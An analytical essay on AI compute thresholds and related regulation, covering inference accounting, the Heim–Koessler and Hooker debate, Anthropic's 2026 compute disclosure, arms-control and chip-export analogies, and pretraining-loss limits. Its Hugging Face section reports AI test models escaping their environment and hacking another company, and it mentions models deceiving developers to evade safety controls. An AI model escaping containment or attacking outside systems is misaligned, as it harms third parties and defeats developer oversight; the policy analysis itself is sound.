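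Pistillo and Villalobos propose a conversion instead. Regulators would convert the additional inference into an equivalent amount of training compute and compare the adjusted total with the threshold. Their example is a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that uses 10^15 FLOP per request instead of a normal 10^11. They describe this increase as three orders of magnitude, though it is four, and treat it as equivalent to 100 times the training compute. The adjusted total is 10^26 FLOP, which is over the European threshold.

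Choosing a "normal" amount is a bigger problem. At 20 training tokens per parameter, a model with N parameters takes 6 × N × 20N = 120N² FLOP to train. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP therefore has about 91 billion parameters and uses 1.8 × 10^11 FLOP to write one token. The normal amount in the example is too little compute to write even that, and 10^15 FLOP is enough for only about 5,500 tokens, an ordinary length for a reasoning model's output. Under this baseline, many ordinary uses would push a model over the threshold. A higher baseline would avoid that, but regulators would have to choose one for each kind of task, because the exchange rate also varies between tasks.

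Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that developers may rarely use heavy inference to get around a threshold, because it makes every request more expensive. They also acknowledge that if inference can substitute for a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in training compute in mathematics and coding, regulators would have to watch models trained with as little as 10^21 or 10^22 FLOP to protect the European threshold. Hundreds of models were already above 10^23 FLOP at the end of 2024, and more were above 10^22.

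Someone would also have to track how much compute is used to run finished models, which is called inference. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examines 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference. Cloud companies could check customers' identities and keep records, as others have proposed for large training runs. But requests to a model are harder to track than training runs because they are shorter, far more numerous and often sent by other programs. Monitoring them would also reveal far more about what individual users are doing. Cloud companies could not monitor people who run downloaded models on their own computers.

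Ansari found that commercial technology already in use could support 15 of the 20 methods. None was adequate against a government running its own models. The ratings are mostly one person's judgement, though a second rater checked seven of them and agreed exactly on five.

European rules already count inference toward training compute when a model writes private synthetic training data, but not when it writes the same text for a customer. Ruiloba Portilla considers it plausible that companies could have each model reason at length to produce training data for a better one, but public data can't show whether they do.

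Legislators could lower the training threshold to account for inference instead of counting it separately. To allow for a hundredfold gain from inference, the EU would have to lower its systemic-risk threshold from 10^25 to 10^23 FLOP, the figure the European Commission already uses to identify general-purpose models of any kind.

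## What have compute thresholds caught and missed?

Defenders of compute thresholds accept many of these weaknesses. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) call compute a "crude proxy" for what a model can do and an even cruder one for the harm it might cause. They still consider it the most suitable measure for deciding which general-purpose models regulators should examine, because better measures are not available early enough.

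### The case for a first filter

The case for compute thresholds starts from the link between compute and capability. A more capable model is more useful to an attacker. People also use it more widely and rely on it more, so its failures do more damage.

The other arguments for compute thresholds are practical. A developer can estimate training compute before training begins and calculate it easily afterwards. A threshold is hard to evade because a developer who cuts compute without improving its methods gets a weaker model. Training costs rise with compute, so a high threshold exempts small developers.

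Outsiders can also check how much compute was used to train a model. Heim and Koessler calculate that one A100, an Nvidia chip from 2020, performs at most 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week, so reaching the European systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP would take about 1,000 of these chips running at full speed for a year. A cloud company knows when it has rented out that many chips, and can confirm the total compute without learning how the model works.

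Test results and risk estimates are better guides to danger than compute, but they require expert work and usually a finished model. The number of users also matters, but nobody knows it before release. Another possible measure is "effective compute", which adjusts the raw total for improvements in method. Researchers disagree so widely about how fast methods improve that a regulator would struggle to defend any particular adjustment.

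Heim and Koessler want a compute threshold to trigger an investigation of a model, whose findings, rather than compute alone, should decide which safeguards the model finally needs. Developers of models above the threshold would notify the government, test the model and assess its risks. Officials would learn what is being built, and companies would have to spend money on understanding it. A regulator could also require precautions at first, as long as developers could drop them if the tests showed they were unnecessary.

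### Hooker's objections

Sara Hooker, who then led the AI company Cohere's research lab, argued in detail against the thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Heim and Koessler agree that she identifies some real difficulties, but think she misjudges what the thresholds are for and misdescribes the laws that use them.

Hooker points out that small models often outperform much larger ones. Aya 23, an 8-billion-parameter model from Hooker's own lab, easily beats BLOOM, an open model from 2022 with 176 billion parameters. But parameter counts don't account for the amount of training data, which compute does. Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP to train, more than BLOOM's 3.9 × 10^23. Even when size is measured by compute, many smaller models still outperform larger ones. Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold gap in compute between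 efficient and inefficient models with the same score.

Hooker also objects that scaling laws, the curves that relate compute to loss, do not predict what a model will be able to do. That is largely right for individual tasks. But a compute threshold still works as a filter if most of the dangerous models are above it, even when their order above it is unpredictable.

A fixed threshold goes out of date as methods improve, and Hooker expected this to happen quickly. Heim and Koessler reply that efficiency improves gradually, which gives regulators time to adjust. They say better methods are a reason to lower a threshold, while evidence that the models above it are fairly harmless would be a reason to raise it. Cheaper computing would be another reason to raise it, because it brings less wealthy developers within the threshold's scope. Their argument depends on somebody making these adjustments,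 and so far nobody has changed either threshold.

A count of pretraining compute leaves out the ability a model gains from fine-tuning, tools and longer reasoning. Heim and Koessler acknowledged that these improvements could help as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, but they recommended counting pretraining alone. They argued that scaling laws described pretraining, and that companies fine-tune the same model too often to keep measuring it again. Fine-tuning also usually took only about 1% as much compute as pretraining, and 14% in the largest case they gave for a general-purpose model. That was a fair description of 2024, but the recommendation is now outdated. Some companies have since scaled up reinforcement learning enormously, and a regulator who counted only pretraining would miss all of that added compute.

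Hooker also complained that governments had never explained why the danger should begin at 10^25 or 10^26 operations. Heim and Koessler do not derive a level either, and they admit that the right one is very uncertain. They argue that a threshold just above existing models gives officials a view of the next generation without their having to know exactly where the danger starts.

Finally, capability is not the same as risk. Heim and Koessler leave most small specialised models, such as the biological tools that worried Pilz and colleagues, to other laws. The 2023 executive order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for such models if they were trained mainly on biological sequences, but that threshold was revoked with the rest of the order.

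Hooker recommends keeping compute as a measure, but with thresholds that change as the field does and an index that combines compute with other signs of risk. Heim and Koessler also want regulators to update the threshold and add other measures, such as capability tests or numbers of users. They disagree about whether compute alone is good enough as a first filter. That depends mostly on how many dangerous models fall below the threshold, which is more a question about what thresholds have missed so far than about scaling laws.

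### Two kinds of error

A filter makes a false positive when it selects a harmless model for review and a false negative when it lets a dangerous one through. Moving a threshold down reduces the false negatives and adds false positives. Suppose developers release 200 models in a year and 10 of them are dangerous. The figures in this table are invented to show the trade-off:

| Threshold | Models reviewed | Dangerous models caught | Unnecessary reviews | Dangerous models missed |
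|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 10 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 40 | 9 | 31 | 1 |

The lower threshold catches three more dangerous models but leads to 27 more unnecessary reviews, so it is worthwhile if missing one dangerous model costs more than nine unnecessary reviews. If a review costs $1 million, the break-even point is $9 million per missed model. Under the state laws, a catastrophe involves more than $1 billion in property damage, so a 0.9% chance that a missed model would cause one is enough to justify the lower threshold.

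One error is also easier to correct than the other. A regulator who examines a harmless model finds out that it is harmless, but nobody examines a model below the threshold, so a dangerous one may be discovered only after it does some harm. This favours a low threshold, at least when crossing it leads to nothing worse than a review.

The argument weakens as the duties get heavier. Developers can challenge the result in Europe but not under the state thresholds, so a harmless model that crosses a state threshold stays covered permanently. Qualified evaluators are also scarce, and a regulator that has to examine 300 models may do a worse job on the 10 that matter.

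California's SB 53 is meant to produce evidence about AI risks for later laws to use, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026). It relies on companies to manage the risks and disclose what they find, while public bodies check their claims. A model the law doesn't cover adds nothing to that evidence, which is another reason to avoid misses. Ziosi lists the choice of which companies to cover as still important for implementing the law.

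### How many models are above the lines

GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the first model known to exceed 10^25 FLOP. By June 2025 Epoch AI had identified more than 30. Only a handful, such as xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, seemed to be above 10^26.

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast that 103 to 306 models will exceed the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 will exceed the American threshold of 10^26 (both 90% confidence intervals). They also expected each year to add more models than the year before. On these figures, nearly half of the models above the European threshold would also be above the American one, so even the higher threshold would no longer apply to only a few exceptional systems.

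Kumar and Manning considered a moving threshold of the kind Hooker wanted, which would cover any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far. Their median forecast was that it would cover 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, a number steady enough for a regulator to plan its staff around. But as the largest run grew, the threshold would stop covering new models that were as capable as older ones it had covered.

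All of these counts rely on outsiders' estimates, because the leading companies usually keep their training compute secret. At the end of 2026, one of them disclosed some information about its training compute.

### What Anthropic disclosed

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that people outside the company generally overestimate how much compute its Claude models need. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports that McCandlish gave the same 10^26 figure as Kaplan for most of that year's models and said that some took much less.

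McCandlish concluded that compute tracks progress at the frontier less closely than outsiders expect, since many recent gains came from better algorithms. As AI systems take over more of the research on those algorithms, progress could speed up even if training runs barely grow. He wanted regulators to consider a model's abilities and the pace of AI-assisted research as well as the size of single training runs.

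California's law is meant to cover the most capable models, but some of the most capable models of 2026 do not meet its definition of a frontier model. This is the clearest false negative so far for a threshold of 10^26. The state's legislators had foreseen a different gap. In the law's text, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), they found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. The models missed in 2026 were at the frontier, and their developer, Anthropic, is one of the largest in the world.

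The practical loss in this case is smaller than it sounds. A company that has trained even one model above the threshold is a frontier developer under SB 53, and must publish a safety framework if its revenue is high enough. Anthropic also publishes long safety reports on its main models without waiting for a law to require them. The next developer to build a leading model below 10^26 operations may publish neither a framework nor safety reports.

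McCandlish's statement gave no compute total for any particular model and did not name any model above the threshold. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on backslashN's post, thought the largest Claude models might be above it, meaning Mythos and Fable, and probably Opus 5.5. If he is right, the threshold caught Anthropic's strongest models and missed several of the ones just below them. That would be much better than missing the frontier altogether, but only Anthropic knows whether it happened.

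Nesov's estimates show how far off a careful outsider can be. He had guessed that the first Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, three times the American threshold. After the disclosure, he considered a figure a quarter of that size, about 7.5 × 10^25, which is below the threshold. He worked from evidence such as the price of using the models and the number of chips Anthropic might have had, and had to guess how efficiently the company ran them.

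Heim and Koessler's claim that outsiders can verify compute therefore holds only for outsiders with access to chip records. A cloud company or a regulator with legal powers could have found out whether these models were above the threshold, but researchers using public information could not, nor could citizens who wanted to know whether the law was being applied.

backslashN called the disclosure bad news for proposed international agreements that would slow AI by monitoring large clusters of chips, because smaller, unmonitored clusters might be enough. Nesov answered that this depends on which abilities are dangerous. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and methods have since become three times as efficient, a developer would still need 10^26 FLOP to match it. The training compute and the efficiency gain are both guesses, and a few more years of similar progress would reduce the requirement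 further.

Anthropic benefits from this account because it makes the company look unusually efficient. But the company also gave competitors useful information and made a case for regulating more of its own models, so the figures are less likely to be simply advertising.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI itself disclosed the incident, and Anthropic and Meta reported similar escapes within days. California said the OpenAI incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

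"Reporting threshold" could refer to the amount of compute or to the seriousness of the event. According to IT之家, McCandlish said the incident fell outside the rules because they relied only on the 10^26 compute threshold. The law's definition of a critical safety incident suggests that the event may instead not have been serious enough to report.

Under that definition, as the National Law Review summarises it, a loss of control counts if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts only if it is on the scale of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to get around safety controls can count without hurting anyone, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

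So a hack that injures nobody and costs far less than $1 billion would probably go unreported even if the model had been trained with 10^27 operations. According to a bill analysis for the California Assembly, if the incident had qualified, OpenAI would have had 15 days to report it, or 24 hours if there was an imminent threat.

The changes OpenAI requested in August also point to the definition. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation. It also reports that OpenAI wanted developers to watch for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. Lowering the compute threshold would accomplish neither change, because they concern when a model is covered and what kind of event counts.

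The compute line may have been a second obstacle, since OpenAI could have had to report the hack only if its models were above 10^26 and the event met the definition of an incident. The hack is therefore weak evidence against compute thresholds in particular, and stronger evidence that a filter can select the right models and still leave the government uninformed if the duties it triggers are too narrow.

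The California Government Operations Agency reviewed the law in *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report published in November. Its recommendations would deal with both obstacles. According to the Governor of California's summary, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the agency wants the state to widen incident reporting and set baseline standards for all AI companies. Independent testers would examine models throughout training, development and deployment, including the stage at which OpenAI's models escaped. The state could also order a company to shut down a model in an emergency. Some of these proposals would need new legislation.

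### The dispute over a federal line

Anthropic described a threshold of 10^26 as a starting point when it supported SB 53. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for models from large AI developers. McCandlish said the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most other developers. The company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, so more of its models would fall between the two thresholds.

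David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected on 30 November to a proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP. He argued that leading models take about 10^27 FLOP, roughly 100 times more, so rules meant for the most advanced systems would also cover much weaker ones. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he also worried the rules would favor rich companies, which could absorb the cost of complying more easily than small ones.

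McCandlish's figures, published four days later, undercut the first part of this argument. If frontier models can take less than 10^26 FLOP, some of them are less than ten times above the proposed line. Sacks may still be right about the very largest systems, since Nesov guessed that Anthropic's next big pretraining run, delayed until January 2027, would take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. But the models that advanced the frontier in 2026 seem to have differed in compute by at least a factor of ten, and a threshold set near the top of that range would miss the efficient ones.

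The cost of training gives some idea of who would be affected. Take a chip with a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second that achieves 40% of it and rents for $2 an hour:

10^25 / (0.4 × 10^15 × 3,600) ≈ 6.9 million chip-hours

6.9 million × $2 ≈ $14 million

That figure covers only one successful run and excludes staff, data and failed experiments. Few independent developers spend that much on a single model, though a well-funded start-up can. At 10^27 FLOP the same calculation gives $1.4 billion, which only a few companies could afford. As chips improve, the price of reaching 10^25 FLOP will keep falling, and more small companies will cross that threshold each year without building models close to the frontier.

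Anthropic's recommendation applies only to large developers, which partly answers the complaint about small ones. A federal law could set that limit with a revenue test like California's. It would also need a rule for small companies that adapt a downloaded model that someone else trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. If the original training counts toward the adapted model's total, a company that spent a few thousand dollars on fine-tuning could be above the threshold.

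Sacks's point about cost would still apply to medium-sized companies just above the revenue line. Anthropic might have to report on more models than any of them and still find the expense trivial, while a smaller competitor with one covered model could notice it. How much this matters depends on what the law requires. Notifying the government and publishing test results costs little next to a $14 million training run, but a yearly outside audit or a licence required before release could cost enough to deter a smaller company from training such a model.

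## What happens when the counted quantity becomes a legal limit?

A developer that would face an expensive audit above 10^26 FLOP has a reason to stop at 9 × 10^25. Compute and capability rose together while developers were free to use as much compute as they thought worthwhile. Once legal duties depend on compute, developers may look for other ways to improve capability, and the relationship could weaken. Economists call this problem Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when governments use them for control.

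A legal limit on a quantity can make it a worse measure of capability, even if everyone obeys the limit. Designers who can't add more of the counted quantity improve whatever is uncounted, so capability rises while the count stays the same. They also tend to build right up to the limit, which makes the count less useful for comparing designs, as when warships all weigh the same but some are better than others.

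### Cruisers of 10,000 tons

In February 1922, Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty to stop a race to build battleships. It capped the combined displacement of each country's battleships and battlecruisers at 525,000 tons for Britain and the United States, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 for France and Italy. A new battleship could displace at most 35,000 tons and carry guns of up to 16 inches.

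The rules for cruisers were looser. Each could displace up to 10,000 tons and carry guns of up to 8 inches, but a navy could build as many as it liked. Most existing cruisers were much smaller and had 6-inch guns. An 8-inch shell weighed about two and a half times as much as a 6-inch one, so a navy that kept to smaller ships risked being outgunned. All five navies were soon building cruisers at or near both limits.

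The navies then competed in quality. The first American cruisers built under the treaty, the Pensacola class, displaced about 9,100 tons and carried ten 8-inch guns, with side armour at most 4 inches thick. The later New Orleans class displaced about 10,000 tons, with nine guns and up to 5 inches of armour. The treaty's tonnage figure excluded fuel, so a fully loaded Pensacola displaced some 2,400 tons more than its official figure. Japan and Italy also cheated by building cruisers more than 1,000 tons over the limit.

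The London Naval Treaty of 1930 added a limit on numbers by capping the total tonnage of cruisers with guns above 6.1 inches. The United States could have 180,000 tons of them, Britain 146,800 and Japan 108,400. Japan then built the Mogami class with fifteen 6.1-inch guns, which kept the ships in the lighter category, and the United States answered with the Brooklyn class, which had fifteen 6-inch guns. After Japan left the treaty system, it refitted the Mogamis with ten 8-inch guns.

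Although tonnage had become a poor way to compare cruisers, limiting it held back the building of battleships for more than a decade. The American proposal that opened the 1921 conference called for scrapping or cancelling 66 large warships totalling nearly 1.9 million tons, and the final treaty kept most of that plan. Britain built two battleships that the treaty allowed, and no other signatory started one until the 1930s. The treaty expired at the end of 1936, and within a year Japan began building the Yamato, which displaced more than 60,000 tons and carried 18-inch guns.

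### Launchers and warheads

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) agreements in 1972. One of them froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles, meaning silos on land and tubes in submarines. Each country could use satellites to count the other's silos and submarines but not to see how many warheads a missile carried, and the agreement did not limit warheads.

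Both countries were fitting missiles with several warheads that could each hit a different target. The table shows how far this went for three groups of launchers, whose number did not change:

| Launchers | Number | Targets they could hit with older missiles | Targets with new missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| American silos refitted with Minuteman III | 550 | 550 | 1,650 |
| American submarine tubes refitted with Poseidon | 496 | 496 | about 4,960 |
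| Soviet silos refitted with the SS-18 | 308 | 308 | up to 3,080 |

These 1,354 launchers could eventually threaten about seven times as many targets as before. SALT I did not cause this increase, since the United States had already tested Minuteman III in 1968 and deployed it in 1970, partly to overwhelm Soviet missile defences. But the agreement left extra warheads as the obvious way to add strength, and anyone who judged the balance by launchers would have missed most of the change.

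Later negotiators chose to count things closer to what worried them. SALT II, signed in 1979, treated every missile of a type tested with multiple warheads as if it carried them, and capped such missiles at 1,200 on each side. The US Senate never ratified it, though both countries largely kept to its limits for several years. The START I treaty of 1991 limited each side to 6,000 warheads on no more than 1,600 missiles and bombers. It assigned each type of missile a fixed number of warheads, and counted a bomber without long-range cruise missiles as one warhead however many bombs it could carry. Under New START, signed in 2010, inspectors counted the actual warheads on selected missiles, but a bomber able to carry 20 cruise missiles still counted as one warhead.

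Better counts needed more intrusive checks. Satellites were enough for silos, while counting warheads meant letting foreign inspectors examine missiles at their bases.

SALT I stopped the growth in silos, which the Soviet Union had been building quickly. Under later treaties, the number of warheads each side could deploy fell from more than 10,000 in 1990, by START's counting rules, to 1,550 under New START, which expired in February 2026. The end of the Cold War explains much of that fall, but the treaties let each side check that the other was also cutting.

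### Chips designed to fit under a limit

In October 2022 the US government restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Under the original test, as SemiAnalysis explains, a chip needed a licence only if it met two conditions together. It had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, and it had to score at least 4,800 for processing. The score is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions, with a transfer rate of 600 and a score of:

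312 × 16 = 4,992

Nvidia needed to reduce only one of the two figures, so it made a version called the A800 with the same processing speed but a lower transfer rate of 400 gigabytes per second. It later turned its stronger H100 into the H800 in the same way. The law firm Simpson Thacher (2023) describes other companies doing the same. According to SemiAnalysis, Nvidia shipped hundreds of thousands of A800s and H800s to China, which performed almost identically to the originals in real AI work. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes the US agency in charge as believing such chips could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability".

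DeepSeek-V3 is the best-known example of what they could do. DeepSeek reported training it on 2,048 H800s for about 2.8 million chip-hours, and its scores on many standard tests were similar to GPT-4o's. The engineers had to write special software to cope with the slower connections, so the limit did impose a cost. But if V3 took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, the chips ran at about a third of their peak speed of 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second. At that rate, the same cluster could have reached Europe's systemic-risk threshold in under six months:

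10^25 / (2,048 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.33) ≈ 1.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 173 days

The US government changed the measure in October 2023. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) announced that the Bureau had dropped the transfer rate and added a threshold for "performance density", the processing score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip for data centres now needed a full licence if it scored at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92. Suppose a company designed a small chip with a score of 1,700 and an area of 270 square millimetres. Three of them together would outperform an A100, but a rule based only on the 4,800 score would not cover them. Their density is 1,700 / 270 ≈ 6.3, so the new rule covers them.

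The revised rule also required exporters to notify the government about somewhat weaker chips, in most cases those scoring at least 2,400. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 148 × 16 = 2,368. It was far slower than the H100 at training, but it had faster memory, which helps in running finished models. In April 2025 the government required a licence for the H20 as well, but a few months later it agreed to allow sales again.

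The controls still kept the unmodified H100 out of legal trade with China, and the 2023 rule extended the ban to the H800. CSET considered it an open question how much the controls would slow Chinese military AI. They also show the value of revising a measure quickly. The consultancy Rhodium Group notes that the agency recognised the flaws in its thresholds and substantially changed them within a year. The naval powers took eight years to limit the number of heavy cruisers.

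### Have developers changed their training plans?

A compute threshold gives developers similar reasons to spend more on inference, which the laws leave out, or to build on existing models instead of training new ones. Pistillo and Villalobos quote the legal scholar Sandra Wachter's warning that a threshold encourages companies to get models under it "without necessarily making those models less dangerous". Developers could also game a limit on pretraining loss, as Kaplan points out.

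Legislators have tried to reduce these incentives by widening what the rules count. The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) notes that New York's bill, as it stood that October, covered some smaller models distilled from large ones. But the 2023 federal order had the same weakness as the first chip rule. According to Ansari, it required reports on computing clusters only if they exceeded both 10^20 operations per second and a networking speed of 100 gigabits per second, so a cluster with slower connections would have been exempt.

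Brookings, a Washington think tank, reports concerns that companies will keep their training compute just below California's 10^26 threshold, or arrange their business to stay under the $500 million revenue threshold. There is no public evidence that any developer has changed a training plan because of a compute threshold.

Some developers check their models against the legal threshold. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, uses the European hardware-based method to estimate that its large model took 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, and notes that this is well below the 10^25 threshold. Reaching the threshold would have taken about 22 times as much compute, so the developer did not need to limit the model to stay under it, and nothing in the calculation suggests that the threshold influenced the design.

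Anthropic probably wasn't trying to avoid regulation when it kept most of its 2026 models within the American threshold, because it had asked for a lower one. Commercial reasons, rather than the law, could explain why OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5.

The lack of evidence is only weakly reassuring. No known model had exceeded 10^26 FLOP when Pistillo and Villalobos wrote in early 2025, and California's law has been in effect for less than a year. Economists detect tax avoidance by looking for unusually many people just below an income limit and unusually few just above it. The same test on AI models would need accurate compute figures, which outsiders mostly lack. Even official figures could blur the pattern, because the European Commission's 30% margin would let a developer whose true total was 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP report 9.1 × 10^24 in good faith.

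A threshold can also lose accuracy without anyone trying to avoid it. Companies already had commercial reasons to do more reinforcement learning and inference, just as the United States had military reasons before SALT I to put several warheads on a missile.

### When avoidance would pay

The usual reply is that a leading company would be foolish to weaken its best model to avoid paperwork. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) argues that compute thresholds put a small burden on the industry because few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and each does so only once or twice a year. The claim about frequency is out of date, since the number of models above the thresholds is growing quickly. There seems to be no published estimate of a frontier developer's compliance costs.

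The cost of avoidance is easier to estimate. On Epoch AI's capability index, ten times the compute adds about 0.39 points, and the frontier has recently gained about 0.56 points a year. Suppose a company planned to use 2 × 10^26 FLOP and halved that to stay within the American threshold:

0.39 × log₁₀(2) ≈ 0.12 points

0.12 / 0.56 ≈ 0.21 years, or about two and a half months of progress

A company competing for the best model would hardly give that up to save a few million dollars. But if it had planned to use 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP, the same calculation gives a loss of only about five days. The reply is convincing for companies whose largest models are far above a threshold, but much less so for those just above it, which are likely to be smaller and to notice the cost of an audit more.

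Keeping a model below the threshold in California's SB 53 also gains a company little once it has trained another model above it. The leading companies' requests suggest that they can accept the law's duties. OpenAI opposed SB 53 but later asked California to strengthen it, as Constantin reported. Large companies may also support rules that are harder on their competitors, so these requests don't show that the duties are light for everyone.

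Heavier legal consequences would change developers' incentives. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares proposals for international agreements and separates thresholds that would trigger licensing or monitoring from those that would prohibit training. Among the four proposals that give figures, the prohibitions begin at between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP. The strictest would also ban post-training above 10^23 FLOP, which would leave developers less room to make up for a smaller pretraining run. A company can pay for an audit and keep its larger model, but a ban would rule that model out, so the company would have the same reason as Nvidia to get as much as possible out of what the rule still allowed.

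## Would measuring capability directly make a better trigger?

AI regulators could measure something closer to the danger than compute, much as arms negotiators moved from counting launchers to counting warheads, which mattered more but were harder to inspect. The main candidates are a model's pretraining loss, its score on a capability index, and its results on tests of specific dangerous abilities. Loss is available earliest and takes the least effort to measure. Tests of dangerous abilities come closest to the harm that legislators want to prevent, but failing one is weak evidence that a model lacks the ability.

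### Pretraining loss

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argued for making pretraining loss a shared measure of AI progress, and published OpenAI's own losses as a first step. Under his proposal, developers would agree not to train models below a certain loss until they could understand and monitor AI systems better. One possible milestone for going lower is a successor to today's monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

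Loss reflects a wide range of abilities in one number, and it can keep falling after a benchmark score has reached 100%. A fall in loss can indicate new abilities before anyone has designed a test for them. Developers can also measure loss before reinforcement learning, which may be the riskier stage.

The warning is vague, though. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's complaint that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

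OpenAI could reach that range soon. GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761, and an unreleased model from November has 0.732. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate for METR that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. At the newer rate:

(0.732 − 0.70) / 0.156 ≈ 0.21 years, or two and a half months

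(0.732 − 0.68) / 0.156 ≈ 0.33 years, or four months

At the older rate, the same falls would have taken about 17 and 28 months. The newer rate is based on less than a year of models, and OpenAI measured all the losses on its own code. Toby Ord suspects that newer models look better partly because they trained on more code.

### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He called loss an excellent research tool and published Anthropic's losses too, but gave three objections to using it as a limit.

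The first is that loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. These are some of Kaplan's figures, as reported in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The scores come from Anthropic's in-house version of Epoch AI's capability index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
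| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Anthropic's internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let o3 through, although o3 scored 12 points higher. The three Claude Sonnet models had the same loss, but their scores differed by more than ten points. Over longer periods, loss does fall as capability rises. Between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Fable 5.2, the loss of Anthropic's models fell by 15% and their score rose by almost 50 points.

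Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress a limit on loss would miss. The analysis covers 19 reasoning models with downloadable parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov fitted a formula that predicts a model's index score from its pretraining loss and its release date. Among models with equal loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best models of this kind:

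6.9 / 13.3 ≈ 52%

If the same held for the leading companies, capping loss would at most halve the speed of progress. The 95% confidence interval for the remaining speed is 35% to 75% of the current speed. Results were similar for web text, code and other material, which is some evidence against Ord's explanation. But the models Ivanov studied came from developers who were free to improve pretraining. Under a cap, companies would put more effort into post-training and might get more out of it. They might also run out of gains sooner without better pretrained models to work on.

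Losses from different companies also aren't comparable. In the table, OpenAI's are around three times Anthropic's, partly because the two companies split text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word, which lowers the average loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 700, but one splits it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,400. Their average losses are 0.70 and 0.50. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens removes this difference, but the companies would also have to use the same test text.

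Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could evade the limit at almost no cost, because customers don't pay for low pretraining loss. Suppose a developer trains a model to reserve a tenth of its probability for a symbol that never occurs. Every correct token then gets 90% of its former probability, and the loss rises by:

−ln(0.9) ≈ 0.105

That would take GPT-6.2 Astra from 0.761 to 0.866, close to GPT-4.5, and a little further training could remove the habit. An auditor would easily spot this trick, but Kaplan's own examples are harder to call cheating. Developers normally make progressively smaller adjustments to the parameters towards the end of pretraining, which lowers the loss. A company could change that schedule, or train the model partly on a goal other than predicting the next token, without making the finished product worse.

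In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) agree that loss can be gamed but think outsiders would probably catch the worst cases. Auditors could read the training code, inspect the data, and give the model some extra training to check for hidden abilities. They admit it may be unclear whether an unusual training method counts as gaming.

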